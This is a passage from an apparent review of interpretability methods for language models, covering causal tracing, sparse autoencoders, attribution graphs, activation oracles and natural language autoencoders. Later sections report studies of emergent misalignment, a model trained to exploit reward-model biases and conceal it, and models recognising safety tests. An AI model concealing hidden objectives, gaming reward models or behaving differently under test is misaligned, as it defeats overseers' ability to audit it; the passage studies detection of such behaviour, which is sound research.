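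They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Some attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) copy the right name, and on clean prompts they give it 58% of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes these heads attend to "John" instead, but otherwise they work normally. Noise splits their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention recovered all of the preference for the right name after replacement, but only about half after noise.

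Part of the gap may arise because the two methods test different things. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so replacing one with the other leaves that shared information intact, and tracing finds only what distinguishes them. Noise removes more information, so there is more to restore. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

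The choice of measure also affects the results. With replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.3 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference (the right answer's score minus the wrong one's). Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has lowered the probability to 0.03, restoring such a component can lower it by at most 0.03.

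Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once, so a peak plotted at one layer describes a group of layers. Restoring layers together typically gives a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend using replacement where a suitable substitute exists, measuring effects by logit difference, and restoring single layers before groups.

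### Does tracing show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing works best at the layers where tracing locates a fact, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, the paper compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

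Those figures alone would be weak evidence, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variance, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

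Their explanation is that the residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing finds where a fact passes through the network on its way to the output, but editing requires knowing where a change will take effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that tracing found the right place. Tracing still helped identify the subject's last token and the MLPs as useful targets for editing.

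Later work mostly supports this division. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest effects were again at the last subject token in GPT-J and three newer models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. The layer where the effects peak is much less stable. In GPT-J, they peaked at layers 2 to 4 for the formula or description of a rule, and at layers 13 to 15 for a particular instance of it. *Moir* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The layer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third phrasing.

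*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that agrees with Hase and colleagues, and chooses layers using gradients rather than causal tracing. Results are more mixed for models that generate text by filling in masked words. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing effects and editing success were strongly correlated across layers in LLaDA (0.98), but much less so in Dream (0.33). These correlations compare layers, so even the one for LLaDA does not show that tracing an individual fact helps to edit it.

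Many editing methods still use tracing to choose a range of layers, which is more defensible than using it to choose a single layer. The gain from tracing may be small. On Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95.2% reliability for editing layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% for editing the last three layers. However, one measure of generalisation was 75.0 with tracing, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers.

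### Tracing individual latents

Restoring a whole activation shows that something in it affects the output, but not what. The activation at "Needle", for example, may represent a landmark, a city and the language of the text at once. Sparse dictionary learning splits activations into narrower units, called latents, but it optimizes them for reconstruction and sparsity, so a latent can have a clear label and no effect on the output. Researchers can combine the two methods by intervening on individual latents to test whether they affect the output.

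Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of every attention module and MLP and on the residual stream after each layer, then wrote each activation as

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $z_i$ is the weight of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its atom, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Keeping $\varepsilon$ means that the model's output does not change. Each latent and each error term can then be a node in a circuit, meaning a part of the network that accounts for one behaviour.

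To find the important nodes, "Sparse Feature Circuits" compares pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measures how much the model prefers "are" to "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in this preference when the node takes its value from the other input. Running the model once per latent would take too long, so the paper estimates the effect from the gradient. If a latent goes from 0 to 3 and the preference rises by 0.2 per unit, the estimate is 0.6. The preference may level off before the latent reaches 3, so the paper samples the gradient at ten points between the two values.

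Such shortcuts seem to lose little accuracy. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared many ways of finding circuits made of whole modules and attention heads. Estimates based on gradients at several points did best overall. On the task with John and Mary in Qwen-2.5, they had an error of 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.49 for exact patching and 0.72 for random circuits. Exact patching was so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain its higher error. It also measures each connection separately, whereas a circuit test removes many at once.

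Marks and colleagues scored a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's preference that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. They used incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes, made up of latents and error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. However, this comparison favours the latents, because each error term counts as one node even though it is an entire vector. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model.

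The hand-interpreted circuit for the sentence type above had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause about the managers, and a third group promotes the matching verb. This is a plausible explanation of how the model handles the sentence, but the circuit does not account for 79% of the behaviour.

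An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Its accuracy on balanced data was only 61.9%. A person inspected the latents in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining afterwards raised it to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data. Nobody had to supply examples that separated gender from profession, which a probe for either one would have required.

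### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits from cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the MLPs' computations. They trained these on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

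To explain a single prompt, researchers add the reconstruction error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. For instance, a latent for basketball might receive 3 units from latents for Michael Jordan, 1 from a latent for sport and 1 from an error term. One fifth of its input would then be unexplained, because the graph does not show where the error came from.

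Two scores measure how much of a graph is explained. Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that does not come from error terms, and the replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because gaps compound along a path, so two steps that are each 80% explained make a path that is 64% explained. With a separate transcoder for each layer, paths are longer, and the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Graphs also need heavy pruning to be readable, and this typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

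A graph can agree exactly with the original model on one prompt without showing its mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by intervening on the model. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 and 6 would give 92. More generally, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. The graph predicts the effects of interventions less accurately over several layers.

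Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Cross-layer transcoders may also simplify too much. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained layer by layer gave a seven-step path through latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version merged into latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model repeats the step. A transcoder is also specific to the weights it was trained on. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which combines attribution graphs with edits to facts, found that an unchanged transcoder fits sharply worse as the number of edits grows, and so edits only one fact per model.

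Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a behaviour other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with the boundary depending on the first year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents and examined those that most influenced the answer.

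Many of the latents were relevant, and finding them took much less manual work than the original analysis. But the resulting explanation was less tidy. The top latent for the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the first year, while another contributed only when the first year ended in 11. A third influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and a fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire selected these latents from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined many, so some of these irregularities may disappear with more prompts. Goodfire also calculated each latent's contribution in isolation, which may not reflect its effect in the running model. It is therefore unclear whether the transcoder distorts the mechanism or shows details that the neuron-based account missed.

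### Testing a proposed variable

Sometimes an investigator already has a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. To solve $17 + 25$, for example, a model might compute whether to carry a one, then use the result to find the tens digit. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for the part of an activation that plays the role of a hypothesized variable, such as the carry. It is a form of activation patching that swaps values only along selected directions in the activation.

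Suppose the variable occupies one direction $w$ of length one. DAS takes the activation $h_b$ from a base input and $h_s$ from a second input, and replaces the first with

$$h' = h_b + \bigl(w^\top h_s - w^\top h_b\bigr)\,w.$$

This gives $h'$ the second input's value along $w$ and the base input's values in every perpendicular direction. For example, the base input could be $17 + 25$ and the second input $30 + 47$, which needs no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ so that as many such predictions as possible are correct. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. A variable can also occupy several directions, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the method that learns how many.

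A perfect score does not prove that the variable is a basic unit. In one of the original experiments, DAS found a perfect match for whether one word implies another, but the representation consisted of parts that encoded the identities of the words. The method also needs a hypothesis and suitable pairs of inputs, so it can't discover variables nobody has proposed.

*RAVEL* (2024) compares methods on facts about entities, such as a city's country, continent and language. A good method has to change one of these facts without disturbing the others. Of five families of methods tested on Llama2-7B, a version of DAS trained on both requirements did best. Mueller and colleagues included part of this test in their benchmark, along with multiple-choice questions and addition. They used labelled examples to learn which neurons, principal components or autoencoder latents to swap and, for DAS, to learn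 the directions themselves. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer (Gemma-2) | City's continent (Gemma-2) | City's country (Gemma-2) | Carried one (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) |
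| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions for the variable in question. Comparing the latents with neurons, which here means the individual coordinates of the activation, is more informative. The latents come from large public dictionaries, but on average they did no better than the neurons in any of these columns.

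This result need not contradict Marks and colleagues' finding that latents gave much smaller circuits than neurons. Mueller and colleagues did not score readability, and a set of coordinates can isolate a variable even if a reader can't make sense of any one of them. Autoencoders therefore offer no clear advantage for swapping a known variable. Latents are more useful when someone has to read the units and decide which ones matter, as in the experiment with the biased classifier.

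No method did well on the carried one. Results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and even DAS reached only 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the variable may have a non-linear representation or may not exist in these models. The attribution graph for "36+59=" makes its absence more plausible, since Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the approximate size and the last digit of the sum on separate paths that combined near the end. This evidence is inconclusive because it comes from a different model, but it shows how researchers can use an unsupervised method to find a better hypothesis to test with a supervised one.

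## Finding behaviour that nobody thought to look for

Probes need labels, and interchange experiments need a proposed variable. An investigator who suspects something is wrong with a model but doesn't know what has neither. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful in this situation. They divide published results by whether the researcher supplies a concept or is trying to discover one. Simple methods usually beat sparse autoencoders at probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept. The successes of sparse autoencoders come from discovery tasks, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

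A concept can be "unknown" here even if it is familiar, as when a researcher understands surprise but doesn't know that it predicts clicks on headlines. A dictionary helps because its list of concepts is long enough to contain the answer and short enough to search. Its errors matter less than in detection, because once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can check for that concept directly in the data without using the latent. For example, a latent that misses a third of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis.

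I put limited weight on the division because Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known. Direct comparisons are also needed to tell whether autoencoders find unknown concepts better than other methods, such as having a language model read the data and propose concepts.

### Hypotheses from a collection of texts

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, made such a comparison. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from texts that each come with an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings, and has three steps:

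1. Convert each text into a single vector with an embedding model, and train a small TopK autoencoder on the vectors.
2. Use a lasso regression to select the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

The method can go wrong if the description doesn't fit the latent. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active, $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text fits the description, and $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation $S(Z)$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts with $Z = 1$ and texts with $Z = 0$, ignoring its sign. Movva and colleagues prove that

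$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}.$$

Suppose headlines that activate a latent beat their rivals 60% of the time and other headlines do so 40% of the time, so $S(Z) = 0.2$. If the latent and the description each apply to a tenth of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.95, the description is guaranteed a separation of at least 0.14. If precision and recall are both 0.8, the guarantee disappears, because the subtracted term is 0.22, which is larger than $S(Z)$. Many descriptions of latents are no better than that, so the evidence for a hypothesis has to come from new data.

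The team therefore tested 20 hypotheses per method on held-out headlines, reviews and US congressional speeches. GPT-4o-mini marked which texts fitted each hypothesis, and a regression on all 20 showed which ones still predicted the outcome.

| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Time and cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam (a supervised network whose units a language model labels) | 24 | 905 minutes, $69.92 |
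| BERTopic (clusters of similar texts) | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC (a language model proposes hypotheses from examples) | 20 | 575 minutes, $11.02 |

Some of the hypotheses were also new. An earlier study of the speeches had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Of 100 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still predicted party after controlling for those phrases. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses to the phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74.

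This is good evidence for the unknown-concepts argument, though the method uses the network only as a tool for finding patterns in texts. The atoms don't have to be the embedding model's own features as long as their descriptions predict the outcome, but a dictionary has to meet a higher standard if it is used to find the cause of a model's behaviour. The same approach works on text that models write. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses latents as tags to compare the outputs of different models, and reports that Grok 4 was more likely than other leading models to state its assumptions.

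### The persona behind emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

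To look for a cause, the OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They ran 44 prompts that elicit the misbehaviour through the model before and after the bad training, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

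The strongest latent was tenth in the ranking. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the imitation because imitating them makes bad advice more likely. The model would then also pick up the characters' other habits.

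The latent also provided an early warning of misalignment. Its activity had clearly risen when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject.

But the team already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and they chose the latents using prompts that elicited it and a grader that detected it. When they ranked latents on the training data alone, without those prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. Somebody reading all 100 descriptions might have noticed them, but nobody has shown that this person would have picked out the right four without a known misbehaviour to test them against.

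### Too many latents to read

A person can read through a list of 100 latents, but a single transcript can produce thousands or millions of active ones. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 300-token answer gives 15,000 activations to read, many of them about grammar or particular words.

In June 2026, Anthropic described a simple remedy, the turn-averaged autoencoder, which averages the residual stream over one user or assistant turn and reconstructs that average. The same answer then has 50 active latents in total. Anthropic trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with an ordinary autoencoder. In one test conversation, the model had wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged autoencoder's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary one's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic.

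Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the turn-averaged latents with the ordinary ones on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones, which often reveal exact phrases. So averaging loses detail, which is acceptable in a first search for strange behaviour but not if the clue is a single word. The results are preliminary, and neither test measures whether turn-averaged latents help an investigator find more problems.

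### A hidden objective

Auditing games test that directly. Researchers train a model to have a secret objective, and investigators who don't know the secret try to find it. Marks and a larger group introduced the best-known game in 2025. Its secret concerned reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Investigators won only if they found the reason behind the model's odd habits.

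Four teams of people played the original game. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using autoencoder latents, attempts to trick the model and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. This shows that access helped, but not whether the weights or the training data mattered, because the successful teams had both.

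Later experiments with AI agents as investigators help to separate the two. Bricken and colleagues found that agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the made-up documents, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

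An autoencoder can therefore reveal a concept unknown to the investigator only if the concept is common enough in its training text for a latent to learn it. HypotheSAEs meets this condition by training on the texts it studies, and toxic characters meet it because they are common in ordinary text. A concept that a model picked up from a few unusual documents may have no latent. Newer methods try to avoid this limit by having a language model write free-form descriptions of activations, without a fixed list of concepts.

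### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by finetuning a copy of the model they want to study. A question to the oracle contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and ordinary text such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at its placeholder:

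$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or even the difference between two activations.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model was following, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. The last task needs no labels and can use any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

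Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with secrets that the oracles had not seen in training. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. For models secretly following coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. The oracle also beat the best earlier internal method, which used sparse autoencoders, at revealing which gender a model assumed its user had. Methods that only prompt the model compete better with the oracle. One of them, which has the model continue a user's message that begins with something like "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

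An oracle can also answer correctly for the wrong reason, by reconstructing the text from the activation and then answering from the text, as any language model could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked it for facts such as the person's favourite food. The open models' oracles were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and Claude Haiku 3.5's was right 35% of the time. So oracles can read some information that is not in the prompt, but not reliably. They also aren't trained to express doubt, and often give a wrong answer where they should give none.

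*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a problem for evaluating oracles. It recommends better conversational data, activations from several layers and tokens at once, and a stronger injection, but predicts that a better unsupervised training task would bring the largest gains.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, have such a task. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and reconstructs it, but the intermediate code is English text. An NLA has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor must produce the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

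Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This reaches an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. On new activations, the verbalizer writes descriptions and receives a higher reward the smaller the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns to lower the same error. Explained variance rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

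In the second stage, the only incentive for true or even readable descriptions is a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier style, so the two parts could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

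The best evidence for NLAs is that they helped explain a fault Anthropic had not understood. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language, long before the answer began and often before any hint of it in the prompt. Few people would have thought to train a probe for the user's native language. The descriptions suggested that somebody had translated prompts into English for training but left the answers in the original language, and the team then found such training data.

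Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The share fell when the team rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, as it should if the measure works. The percentages mean little, because a transcript counts if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens shows such a sign. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure found fewer cases of the model recognising the test than its written reasoning showed.

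### The game again, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replayed the game about reward models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that did not include the made-up study. Without access to the model's training data, the investigator found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the NLA and in under 3% without it. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. It had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

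A success rate of 12% to 15% can still be useful, but only if somebody can recognise the right answer. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time, but eight or nine of the ten reports would usually be wrong.

Two details of the design favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on text about the Oxford study, so the verbalizer's output may have come partly from that training rather than from the activations. This might not matter to an auditor, since any copy of a suspect model would have the same advantage, but it weakens the result as evidence about what the activations contain. The team also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned single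 biases but not reward models.

Ordinary text search is hard to improve on when an auditor has the right documents. When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing.

### The Jacobian lens

The simplest way to turn an activation into words is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last. It often works badly in early layers, where the model may represent things differently. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, accounts for what the later layers do. It uses Jacobians, which are matrices of derivatives that record how small changes in an activation affect the later computation. For each layer, the lens averages these matrices over many tokens and uses the average to translate any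 activation from that layer into a list of words. The main finding of the paper that introduced the lens, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, is that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing.

A plain average gives every token equal weight, including those with very noisy derivatives. Suppose moving along some direction changes the score for "rabbit" by 2 and 3 at two typical tokens and by −11 at a noisy one. The average is −2, which has the wrong sign. Without the noisy token, it is 2.5. The J++ lens, from October 2026, groups similar activations, computes an average for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad groups. The J++ lens also computes the derivatives differently and filters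 out words that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

The lens is a single matrix per layer, and once those matrices have been calculated, using it takes almost no compute. But it returns separate words. A list with "reward", "bias" and "chocolate" might give an investigator a useful lead, but would not show how the three are connected.

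### Fluent and false

| Method | What the analyst reads | Result in an audit | Cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled latents from a fixed list | No reliable help with the hidden objective when trained on generic text | High to train at full size, very low to run | The concept has no latent, or the label is wrong |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Secret word in 21% of cases, against 4% for earlier internal methods | 10 to 90 GPU-hours to train | A confident guess that the question prompted |
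| NLA | A few paragraphs per activation | Hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts, against under 3% without it | About 580 GPU-hours for the second stage on a model with 27 billion parameters, and about 500 tokens per activation | Invented details |
| Jacobian lens | A list of words | – | One matrix per layer | Stray words, and no link between them |

The compute needed to run NLAs limits their use more than the compute needed to train them. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for longer transcripts unless the analyst describes only a sample of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder or a probe can process every token while a model is running.

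The last column shows the more serious problem. A badly labelled latent also misleads people, but its activity is a fixed calculation from the activation, so anyone can look at more examples and correct the label. An NLA generates new text each time, and nobody can trace a sentence back to a part of the activation. Some of that text is false. For example, given a passage about Korean history, an NLA may name a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

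Such errors are easy to catch because the analyst has the original text. Statements about what the model was "thinking" can't be checked this way, and there is no reason to assume they are more accurate. For statements about the text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so a better reconstruction doesn't mean a more accurate description.

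Another problem with oracles is that the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording of the questions changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. An NLA gets no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

When a finding matters, it is sensible to treat the description as a lead and confirm it by another method. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA's description suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph built from sparse latents supported this. Fixed dictionaries may be more useful for checking such leads than for finding them.

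### Where the large teams are placing their bets

Since changing course in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has chosen problems that it considers essential for artificial general intelligence to go well, and has measured progress on "proxy tasks", smaller problems with a measurable result. Nanda, who leads the team, points to Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from treating safety tests as tests, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. On this view, a method that seems to explain a lot must still prove useful on a task.

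Anthropic has moved towards methods that produce words. It used NLAs in the safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that models translating between text and activations could become researchers' main way of working with a network's internals. But the company is still developing sparse autoencoders, including the turn-averaged version. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues became more optimistic about sparse autoencoders after the persona work, in which they had provided hypotheses to test sooner than simpler methods did.

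Some researchers think the turn away from autoencoders has gone too far. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a post by agarriga, argues that many latents have a clear meaning and that circuits built from them can include an error term that shows where the dictionary falls short. However, agarriga admits that autoencoders never helped in their own research. The post also attributes the similar label scores for trained and random networks to poor automatic labelling, which should improve as language models do, though even accurate labels can score well on both kinds of network.

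agarriga's main argument is that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to understand fully how it works. Google DeepMind's team would not necessarily disagree, but it no longer makes full understanding its goal. The case against autoencoders as a tool for discovery is also thinner than the case against them as detectors. It rests largely on one game, in which the decisive concept came from made-up documents that the dictionary's training text left out. A fairer trial would hide several objectives, some built on common ideas and some on rare ones, and give every method the same text to learn from.

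## Choosing the unit of analysis: neurons, weights, directions or curved shapes

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumptions that a network's features are directions in activation space, and that there are too many features for single neurons to be the right unit to study. Researchers have challenged both. In late 2026, several groups argued that the neurons of current language models can be interpreted as they are. Others decompose the network's weights instead of its activations, or look for features shaped like circles and other curves.

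### What a neuron does in a current model

Most recent language models have gated MLPs. Neuron $i$ takes two inner products with the incoming vector, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i.$$

The SiLU function is a smooth version of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so $g_i$ acts as a gate on $u_i$. When $u_i = 2$, $a_i$ is 5.7 if $g_i = 3$ but only $-0.3$ if $g_i = -3$. When $g_i = 3$ and $u_i = -2$, $a_i$ is $-5.7$.

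The neuron then adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector. A neuron can therefore either add or subtract $w_i$, and most of the recent studies treat these two "poles" separately.

The output of the whole MLP is $\sum_i a_i w_i$, which has the same form as $Dz$. The vectors $w_i$ therefore already form a dictionary, with no reconstruction error. This dictionary is also overcomplete for the residual stream, since Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, giving about 459,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. It is unclear whether people can interpret these vectors and whether few enough of them matter at a time.

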